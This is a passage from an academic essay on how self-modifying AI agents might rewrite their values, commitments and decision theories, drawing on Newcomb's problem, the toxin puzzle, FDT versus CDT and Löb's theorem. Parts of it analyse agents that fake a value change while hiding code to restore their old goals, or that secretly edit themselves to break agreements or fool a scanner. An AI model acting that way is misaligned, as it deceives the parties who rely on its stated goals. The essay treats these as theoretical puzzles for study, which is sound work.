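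### Agents that others can inspect

Omohundro noted that a machine might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and then reveal the change to an opponent. Bostrom suggested that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop these remarks into a general argument about artificial general intelligence. They argue that such an agent will typically change its utility function when it expects the change to serve the old one, cares how other agents will treat it, and has a utility function those agents can at least partly observe. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues think a strong version of it fails where agents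 have to deal with others of comparable power, because an agent's intelligence will then influence which goals it gives itself.

The ability to edit oneself makes reputation a weaker substitute for these edits. An agent that needs partners in future has a reason to keep its word now. But if it can win back trust after publicly breaking a promise by visibly rewriting itself, it has less to lose by cheating, and its partners have less reason to rely on its reputation. They may also come to expect the rewriting. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that compels people to tell the truth, which anyone could cast on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial. Once such a spell existed, people would distrust anyone who declined to use it.

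However, being visibly honest isn't always an advantage. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If the agent can't lie, the attacker can infer weakness from its silence, because it would have announced strength. If losing the castle counts as 100 and a raid as 20, an agent that can't lie expects to lose 50, while a known liar loses 20 because the attacker stays unsure. Two agents' commitments can also be incompatible. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80 dollars of a 100-dollar split will probably get its 80, but two such agents splitting the money will get nothing.

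Faking a change would serve an agent's old values better than really changing, because a real change will sometimes lead the agent to act against those values. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might sincerely change its utility function, but first hide a program near its code to restore the old function later. The program would have to work against the agent's will, because by then the agent would want to keep its new values. Other agents would trust the change less if they suspected such a program, and the changed agent would have to use resources to search for anything its earlier self had hidden.

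Even a sincere change can go badly for the old values. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks, which seal an alliance by both adopting a utility function that gives half weight to each. Both expect to get more of what they originally wanted. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Giving in scores higher on their shared utility function, because peace will produce so many thumbtacks. The paperclip agent has then agreed to two changes, each an improvement by the values it had at the time, and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. An agent can drift just as far through small edits. The paperclip agent could have protected itself by making the first change only with a rule against any later change that was worse by its original values. But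 its ally wants the new values to be hard to dislodge, and will trust it less if the old ones can still replace them.

Bostrom thought that agents able to change their goals "flexibly and transparently" could use this ability to enforce deals. That seems right when the deal is made, but afterwards each party needs the other to be much less flexible. Miller and colleagues also consider agents that all have the same technology and compete so fiercely that falling slightly behind means death. Each agent can then gain an edge by giving a little more weight to being an attractive ally and a little less to its original goal, until almost nothing of that goal remains. They might avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, perhaps with an edit that only one neighbour could see.

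### Intending to do what one will have no reason to do

People can't rewrite their utility functions, but they can form intentions. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considers a nation that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies would expose a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that forming the intention would still be right, because intentions can have "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not the intention is carried out. Those effects are nearly all that matters in this case, because if the intention deters the attack, the nation never has to act on it.

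Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent couldn't form this intention, because it sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. If it doesn't treat them as conclusive, it isn't moral, and if it does but is still disposed to retaliate, it isn't rational. Someone might produce the disposition by sheer effort, but Kavka denies that this would be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to come, in an appropriate way, from the agent's view of the reasons for the act. He accepts that such situations are rare, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, likewise warns against finding the paradox in every case of deterrence.

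*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the problem without the morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. It would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You needn't drink it to be paid, and the money will be in your account hours before you would have to drink. Like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who rewards people for the choice they seem likely to make, the billionaire pays for a state of mind. But tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and apparently no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so how can you intend to do it? According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, it is widely agreed that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention just by making a decision.

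An agent that can edit itself could instead write the intention into itself just before midnight, let the billionaire's scanner find it, and delete it at 12:01. Whether this earns the money depends on whether the state was an intention. An intention normally settles what one will do and shapes other plans around it. Someone who really intended to drink the toxin would cancel tomorrow's dinner. This agent knows it will delete the state, so it doesn't expect to drink the toxin and won't cancel the dinner. It has installed, at best, a copy of the part of an intention that a scanner can detect.

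The agent could do better by also erasing its knowledge of the plan and leaving the deletion to a timer. At midnight it would then expect to drink the toxin and would cancel the dinner, and if the timer failed, it would go on to drink. This looks like an intention. By Kavka's standard it still wouldn't be a rational one, since it isn't based on any reason the agent sees for drinking, but the agent could fix that by giving itself a brief craving for the toxin. So it seems that a self-editing agent could win the million, but only with more than the smallest possible edit. It would have to change its expectations, its other plans and perhaps its desires to match, because a state unconnected to any of these is hardly an intention.

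### Is it rational to act on a disposition worth having?

The philosopher David Gauthier has a simpler reason for thinking that you can intend to drink the toxin. He thinks drinking it would be rational. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts from an example of Hume's. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together than by working alone. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so each harvests alone.

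Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) recommended "constrained maximisation" in such cases. The agent should have whatever dispositions best serve its aims, and act on them even when a particular act doesn't serve those aims. The 1994 article applies the same idea to deliberation. A way of deliberating is rational if it best serves the agent's aims, counting both the acts it leads to and the opportunities it creates. A farmer who deliberates this way can sincerely assure the neighbour that he will return the help, and it is rational for him to return it when the time comes.

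The article adds that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Returning the neighbour's help passes this test, and so does drinking the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. In the deterrence example, retaliating after an attack fails the test, because it would bring the agent's losses to 300, whereas without the commitment it would have lost only 100. In the article, Gauthier withdrew his 1984 defence of deterrence.

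Gauthier's later theory readmits some threats as parts of a general policy, so MacIntosh (2013) is a little too simple in saying that the earlier theory counts both assurances and threats as rational and the later one only assurances. Suppose our agent has met twenty neighbours, been attacked once and retaliated. It has lost 300, when it could have expected to lose 1,000 with no policy of retaliation, so retaliating passes the test. An "apocalyptic" threat still fails. If a threat reduced the chance of an attack to one in ten thousand, and carrying it out meant losing 100,000, the expected loss would be only about 10. But if the threat failed to deter an attack, the agent would lose far more by carrying it out than the whole policy had saved. A rational agent would know that it wouldn't carry out the threat, and so couldn't sincerely make it.

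Other philosophers deny that the merits of a commitment do anything to justify the act. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, describes the division before Gauthier changed his mind. Kavka and Lewis treat making a threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions, whereas Gauthier and Dworkin think that a justified threat needs no second justification when the time comes. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sides with Kavka and Lewis. If you justify drinking the toxin by saying that you rationally intended to, you are appealing to your overall self-interest. But so does your reason for not drinking, and by then drinking can affect your self-interest only by causing a day of pain.

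Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks Gauthier's theory with a different example. Two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by turning himself into someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a careless moment, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier originally accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that you needn't stick to a disposition once it has made your life worse overall. So Parfit adds that ignoring threats once saved the second man's life, so the disposition has been a gain overall, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under the revised theory, it is still rational for him to keep the coconut and die.

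To avoid this, Gauthier could say that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is worth having at the time of the act. Parfit replies that this would ruin the defence of keeping promises. Trustworthiness is useful while you are negotiating an agreement, but once you have to keep it, you might do better to become selfish for just long enough to break it in secret. Few people could manage this, but an agent with fine control over itself could do it every time. For such an agent, the amended theory recommends much the same acts as ordinary maximisation, so the first farmer again harvests alone.

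Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his theory. Parfit doesn't think this would make it true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false. Parfit seems right to me, though the dispute affects an agent's behaviour less than one might expect.

Both theories tell an agent to acquire the dispositions that serve it best, but they disagree about whether its later acts are rational. The disagreement matters in practice to people who can't become disposed to do what they consider irrational. They might benefit from believing Gauthier, while an agent that can install the disposition directly doesn't need that belief.

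### Resolute choice and Ulysses

An agent that expects to abandon a good plan can either prevent itself from doing so or resolve to carry the plan through. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends the second course in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will prefer at each later stage and considers only the plans it would then be willing to complete. In the deterrence example, it would pay up to 35 for a lock. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan overall and carries it out because it has adopted it. It does not need a lock, because deleting the disposition after an attack would depart from the plan. It therefore gets the same protection without paying, as long as the neighbour can recognise its resolve.

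Gauthier argues for resolve in a similar way. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. If this would convince the billionaire, the million dollars would be worth a miserable night. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to simply decide to drink, and so sleep in comfort. But someone strapped to a couch doesn't choose to drink, so the example shows that you can benefit from having no choice, and drinking may still be irrational when you do have one. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen over the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it.

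McClennen also speaks of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it. Bratman's own account begins with Ulysses, who ties himself to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens. Ulysses manages himself successfully over time but doesn't govern himself, because the ropes determine what he does while the sirens sing. To govern yourself over time, you must act from your own standpoint at each stage, and your plans must connect the stages.

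A reflex to retaliate that the agent cannot delete is like the ropes, but an installed desire for revenge is harder to classify, because the agent that strikes back is doing what it most wants to do at that moment.

Bratman thinks willpower can be a form of self-governance. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by the evening you will think it better to have more. Keeping the resolution seems to go against your standpoint at the party. But if you also care about governing your own life over time, this concern may be enough to make you favor the single drink again. The same concern doesn't support drinking the toxin, because Bratman's test is how you will regard the act once the whole plan is over. You would regret having given in at the party, but you would also regret having drunk the toxin. An agent that lost 200 by retaliating, and still had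 its original values, would presumably regret retaliating too. Bratman's kind of resolve could therefore help the agent resist temptation, but it wouldn't make the threat credible.

The test works for people because they can't choose what they will regret. An agent that could edit its regrets might drink the toxin and then delete any regret about drinking it, or break its resolution at the party and make itself just as content. Its later attitudes would be a poor guide to whether it had governed itself, unless something other than convenience determined which regrets it kept.

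## Which decision theory would an agent choose to have?

An agent that can edit any step of its reasoning can change its desires, its dispositions, and the rule that turns its beliefs and desires into choices. Decision theorists disagree about which rule is right, and an agent following one of the standard rules would sometimes do better, by that rule's standards, to replace it.

### Newcomb's problem

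The disagreement goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. He named it after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A predictor examines you and forecasts what you will do. You then choose between taking only an opaque box and taking both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if she forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if she forecast that you would take both. She is right 99 per cent of the time and has left by the time you choose.

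Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. It treats the act as evidence about what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you judge an act only by what it would cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and your choice can't change that. If *p* is your probability that it is full, taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars and taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Causal theorists admit that people who take one box usually leave richer, but say the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

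With these sums of money, the two theories disagree whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors that could reach this accuracy with present technology by exploiting statistical patterns, and argues that taking both boxes is clearly right in such cases. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction is different because it would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell that they weren't the real one. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice would help determine what goes into the box. CDT would therefore recommend taking one box, though it recommends taking both with any other kind of predictor.

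### An edit at seven in the morning

Suppose a causal agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. This is the example in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online article that defends a rival to CDT. The agent expects to face the boxes at nine, and knows that the predictor will scan its brain at eight. It can reason as follows:

1. The scan will show whatever agent exists at eight, so an edit made at seven will affect the forecast.
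2. If I leave myself alone, I will take both boxes and the predictor will probably foresee it. I can expect $11,000.
3. If I make myself into an agent that takes one box, she will probably foresee that instead. I can expect $990,000.
4. The edit would cause the better result, so I should make it.

The agent would pay up to $979,000 for the edit. It still thinks that anyone standing in front of the boxes at nine should take both. But the predictor, like the robber and the hostile neighbour, responds to what the agent is like, and at seven it can still change what the predictor will find.

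Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent at six and will base her prediction only on that scan. She may be just as accurate, because she can foresee the edit. But at seven the agent can no longer affect the scan, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed.

| When the predictor scans the agent | Expected result if it will take both boxes | Expected result if it will take one | What CDT recommends at seven |
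|---|---|---|---|
| At eight | 11,000 | 990,000 | Become a one-boxer |
| At six | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | 1,000,000*p* | Remain a two-boxer |

The edit can help only if the predictor's information depends causally on it, so the time of the forecast is irrelevant. If she waits until nine to decide but uses only the scan from six, the second row still applies. The edit would also be useless against a predictor who knew only the agent's nationality and relied on a tendency of Scots to take one box.

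An agent that couldn't edit itself might pay someone $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it left the $1,000 behind. When it reached the boxes, it would gladly pay another $100 to send the gunman away. Arbital compares this to paying a dollar to throw a switch and another to throw it back, which economists usually regard as irrational.

A causal agent wouldn't accept every commitment of this kind. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking does no harm. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, cite Burgess (2004) for the point that a causal agent would eagerly bind itself to take one box, if the commitment took effect before the forecast, but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke. The first commitment makes the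 agent more likely to get the million, but the second doesn't affect its risk of cancer.

### Son of CDT

The causal agent's best edit at seven is therefore a mixed rule, under which it takes one box if the predictor's information depends on the edit and both boxes otherwise. People who work on these problems call this rule "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an agent with this rule acts as if it controlled anything that is both logically correlated with its choice and causally downstream of the agent's creation.

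The rule gives strange results when the agent meets its own copy. Suppose each can cooperate or betray the other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agent cooperates with a copy made after 7 a.m. but betrays one made at 6 a.m., even though that copy edited itself in the same way at 7 a.m. and the two are still identical. Any agents that son of CDT creates will keep the 7 a.m. cutoff, because moving it would gain nothing by son of CDT's standards.

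An agent with the mixed rule can also expect less money than one whose rule has no exception. Against an accurate predictor who scanned it at six, it can expect $11,000, while an agent that took one box from everybody could expect $990,000. A commenter on *Can you control the past*, an online essay about such cases, makes this complaint about son of CDT, saying that it still neglects correlations from before the edit. The causal agent would reply that at seven it had no way to get the extra money. Nobody has written out the rule in full, and the commenter hedges about how well anyone understands it.

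### An evidential agent would pay too

An agent that follows EDT takes one box no matter when the predictor scanned it. But it has trouble when it learns too much before it acts. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

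An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whatever she announces. If she says it will win its bet, winning $2 is better than winning $1, and if she says it will lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can therefore expect to lose $7 overall. A causal agent ignores the announcements, since they don't affect the games, and can expect to win $7 by betting on the Yankees. The evidential agent can predict this before the first announcement, so it would pay up to $14 to become an agent that bets on the Yankees whatever it hears.

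### Is the trouble only that agents can't bind themselves?

Some philosophers think that results like these are no objection to either theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations. In their main example, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, first half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, with each offer coming in half the time of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does with the others, since one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

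Meacham draws a general principle from their argument that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He then shows that this principle helps EDT more than CDT. An evidential agent that can bind itself will commit to the Yankees before the first announcement, so the baseball case no longer counts against EDT. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent can't bind itself early enough to affect that forecast, so it will take both boxes and stay poor.

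Meacham rejects the principle anyway, because an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and telling Eve that she would be fine in a different situation doesn't help her in this one. Omniscience would be useful too, but a theory whose advice was terrible for everyone who wasn't omniscient would still be a bad theory. He also describes "cohesive decision theory", a rule that avoids the disaster without any binding. The agent works out which complete strategy was best according to its initial beliefs, and follows it. That strategy can still prescribe different actions depending on what the agent learns.

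The principle is most reassuring for agents that can edit themselves, because they really can bind themselves. Eve, for example, could delete her taste for apples after the hundredth piece. But an agent can't edit itself before it exists or before it acquires the power to do so, and son of CDT does badly in exactly the cases where it would have needed to.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule that an agent would have no reason to replace. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048 will show the same answer, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function as the agent, so the agent should imagine her forecast changing along with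 its choice, and take one box. A lesion doesn't compute the function, so the agent should imagine that its choice leaves its risk of cancer unchanged, and smoke.

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) has nothing to gain at 7 a.m. by editing itself for Newcomb's problem, because it would already take one box at nine, whether the predictor scanned it at six or at eight. FDT aims at reflective stability in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents need no binding commitments because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

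They also use the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death will be waiting tomorrow wherever he has predicted the man will be, and the man could flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. A functional agent stays, since it will die in either city. A causal agent imagines changing cities while Death's location stays fixed, so it prefers to flee when it expects to stay, and to stay when it expects to flee. Because it treats its choice as independent of Death's forecast, it would even refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it a 50 per cent chance of escaping. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced the case to decision theory, attributed the strangeness to the situation and thought that a doomed man's reasons really are unstable. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as the answer to counterexamples of this kind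 against CDT and to another set against EDT.

### What the critics say

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on the Yudkowsky and Soares paper, Schwarz objects to the acts that FDT recommends. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never face anything similar again. FDT tells you to refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

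Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches only people she expects to pay. If she misjudges one person in a hundred, a person disposed to pay loses about $1 on average, and one disposed to refuse loses $10,000. Refusing is the better policy only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in a million, and even then it saves less than a dollar on average. FDT therefore recommends ruin in this example only if the blackmailer is an extraordinarily accurate predictor, which is the kind Schwarz had in mind.

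MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a more vivid case. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in Left because the simulation took Right, and would have left the box empty if it had taken Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take Left, which violates the principle that someone who is certain what each act will bring about should choose the act with the best outcome.

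The decision theorist Abram Demski replied in the comments that the case should include how people come to face it. An agent disposed to take Left almost never sees a bomb and nearly always saves the $100 that an agent disposed to take Right always pays. Given the problem's probabilities, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty box, an agent can take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, and the problem disappears. MacAskill's objection therefore requires that the simulation also saw a bomb.

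Demski's reply explains why someone would want to be disposed to take Left, but it doesn't make burning any more attractive to a person looking at the bomb. Causal theorists have this problem too. A causal agent that could edit itself before the simulation, and that valued its life at less than 10²⁶ dollars, would make itself take Left. If the resulting agent, son of CDT, then found the bomb, it would burn just as an FDT agent would. The real difference between the two positions is that the causal theorist can still call the final act irrational.

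FDT also gives some advice that a causal agent would never edit itself to follow. In another of Schwarz's cases, you know that having a child would make your life miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You value existing, so FDT recommends having the child. But neither your decision nor editing yourself can cause your own birth, so a causal agent given the power to edit itself as an adult would choose to remain childless.

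A deeper problem is that FDT requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. As Schwarz points out, it would then be true both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two boxes and that it would contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions. Arbital answers that CDT's suppositions don't match the world either. If two thirds of people take one box, an undecided CDT agent may calculate that taking both is worth about $667,667, although people who take both usually get $1,000.

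MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means in that country. This problem seems especially serious for agents that make small edits to themselves. If an agent changes one step of its reasoning between the scan and the choice, FDT needs a way to determine whether the predictor's old model still represents the same function, and nobody has supplied one.

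Schwarz suggests leaving the decision theory alone and changing the agent's values instead. Suppose two copies each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and leaves the other with ten. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as its own, silence is never worse than confessing and is sometimes better, so ordinary causal reasoning leads both to stay silent. Similarly, a proud agent that would rather be ruined than give in doesn't attract blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this hardly matters in a world like ours. For an agent deciding how to edit itself, his method has a drawback that FDT avoids, because the new values will also govern situations where no one is making predictions.

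### Environments that reward an algorithm

Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you will do, not to how you decide. Other environments might respond to the algorithm itself. The online post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives an example. Your mother, who can tell when you are lying, offers to pay for your lunch if you make yourself so disgusted by eating animals that you become a vegetarian. Refusing meat without feeling the disgust would not earn you the lunch.

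No decision procedure is best everywhere. For any procedure, there could be a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone except the agents that use it, and any other procedure would do better there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand.

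They admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes every agent that acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but that functional agent always loses and other agents may not. Causal theorists can also object that Newcomb's problem is unfair by their standards, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. Arbital accepts that each theory has its own idea of a fair problem.

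An agent that can edit itself may be able to profit from unfair environments. If it expects to meet someone who pays only agents that choose the alphabetically first option, it can temporarily become such an agent, provided that it can arrange to change back. An agent that follows FDT would do this too if the reward were large enough. Reflective stability therefore always depends on what the agent expects to meet, and FDT is reflectively stable only as long as nobody offers a large enough reward for abandoning it.

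### Does choosing a theory show that it is correct?

Defenders of FDT often argue that CDT can't be right because an agent who followed it would abandon it. In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms asked the underlying question of which decision rules would recommend themselves for a whole series of decisions. In Meacham's more exact version, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its users follow are among those it ranks highest. Meacham sets aside agents that expect to forget things, change their values or break the rule, since their reasons for wanting a different strategy may have nothing to do with the rule's merits. Even with those agents excluded, CDT is not self-recommending in the case of Satan's apple, and neither is EDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

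*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) gives the best short argument that a decision theory can't be correct if it implies that using it is irrational. A correct theory permits exactly the rational acts, and it could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always gives the right answer. Pettigrew doesn't claim that a theory is correct whenever it permits its own use, because a theory that permitted everything would meet that condition. Arbital gives the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which always recommends the alphabetically first option. An agent using it would choose it over causal decision theory.

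Ordinary expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test. In every problem, it selects an option with the highest expected utility, so an agent that doesn't know which problem it will face can't expect more utility from any other theory. Several theories that allow for special attitudes to risk, or for imprecise probabilities, fail the test. But Pettigrew assumes that the states of the world are independent of what the agent chooses, and Newcomb's problem is difficult because the forecast isn't independent of the agent's choice.

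This assumption also limits the general argument. When a theory affects the world only through the acts it selects, it would be very odd if the correct theory implied that agents shouldn't use it. But if others can inspect the agent, having the theory also has effects. Suppose a mind reader fines everyone who uses the correct theory of rational choice, whatever that is. If the fine is large enough, the theory should imply that its users ought to give it up, but it would still be correct. Parfit made a similar point against Gauthier when he insisted that a useful belief can be false.

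The philosopher James Joyce defends causal decision theory (CDT) with two characters. Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while Irene takes one and gets a million. Rachel can wish she were like Irene, because the predictor gives people like Irene better options, without admitting that Irene chose well from the options she had. MacAskill thinks we can say everything we want by applying CDT to acts and characters separately. On his view, it may be right to become someone who takes one box and still wrong to leave the $1,000 behind when the time comes to choose.

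A defender of FDT can reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to which theory they hold. Rachel could have been rich by being someone who takes one box for any reason. A theory of practical rationality is supposed to help us get what we want. Under CDT, agents should pay to stop their later selves from following it, and those later selves should then pay to escape that constraint, although they have learned nothing that their earlier selves didn't foresee. It seems simpler to have one account of how to choose than to have one account of rational choice and another of the irrational algorithm that a rational agent would install.

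This counts against CDT but doesn't refute it. To get from "an agent would choose to have this theory" to "this theory is correct", we need to exclude environments that reward a theory for irrelevant reasons. The two sides disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is such an environment, so the inference can't settle their dispute.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) makes the comparison more precise but does not remove this difficulty. It scores decision theories by what would happen if someone imposed each of them on a whole population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the highest-scoring theory is a new "personal decision theory", on which agents should maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. This kind of result could help answer what Schwarz calls the engineer's question, which is what to teach or build.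 A causal theorist could accept the result and still deny that the highest-scoring theory determines which act is rational.

An agent that can edit itself faces the engineer's question in practice, and its answer depends on the theory it starts with. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent and a functional agent will behave alike towards every predictor who scans them after they gain the power to edit, but differently towards predictors with older information. Further reflection won't remove this difference, because each agent is already doing what its original theory recommends.

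## Can an agent know what its own changes will do?

The proof that a realistic agent keeps its values assumes that the agent knows what every edit will do. So does the causal agent's calculation that it should become a one-boxer. A real agent would have to predict the effects of its edits using the same machinery it was thinking of changing. Logic and mathematics limit how well it could do this.

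### Edits that have no name

An agent that chooses its next policy by name, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, can't have a name for every policy. Suppose each name is the text of a computer program. We can list all the programs that define a policy, shortest first, and separately list all the histories the agent might face. Some policy does something different from the first program on the first history, something different from the second program on the second history, and so on. It differs from every program on the list at least once, so none of them defines it, and it has no name.

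Cleverer names wouldn't help. Suppose there were *n* policies, and each served as its own name. A policy is like a table with a row for each history, and because histories record the agent's edits, the table would have at least *n* rows. Each way of filling it in is a policy, so there would be at least 2ⁿ policies, which is more than *n* even when *n* is infinite.

An agent that can make "any edit" can make, at most, any edit it can describe. Everitt and colleagues prove that we can always add a name for an optimal policy, by inventing a label for the policy that always performs the best act in the world and then chooses the same label again. But naming a policy doesn't give the agent a program that carries it out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer could run. If the best policy is also uncomputable, an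 agent that can install only programs has to settle for a different policy.

The naming limit hardly matters for a physical agent with finitely many parts, because it has finitely many possible arrangements and each could have a name. The agent's difficulty is finding out which arrangements are any good.

### Edits that come with a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change is better. It starts with axioms about its hardware, program and surroundings, and part of the program searches for proofs. For example, if the machine proves that a new sorting routine would always give the same results as the old one in less time, and its axioms are true, it can install the routine safely. It can even replace the part that searches for proofs.

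Because of this caution, the machine passes over every good edit for which it can't find a proof. In practice, programs that rewrite their own code rely on tests instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit themselves and keep a family tree of the resulting versions. The usual method is to build on the versions with the highest test scores, but the researchers found that a version's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. A test measures what an edited agent can do now, but the agent also needs to know what its successors will do.

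A proof could in principle cover those successors too, but a theorem of logic limits what the agent can prove about them. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the act is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system but will think of acts the agent hasn't thought of. The agent must first prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.

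The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". Then for any statement P:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

In words, if a system can prove that P is true provided P has a proof, then it can already prove P. This is surprising, because "if I can prove it, it's true" sounds like a modest thing for a reasoner to believe. The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then P":

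1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T can also verify that it has proved L, so it proves P.
2. T can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P. We assumed that it proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can verify this as well, which gives it □L. By step 2, it proves P.

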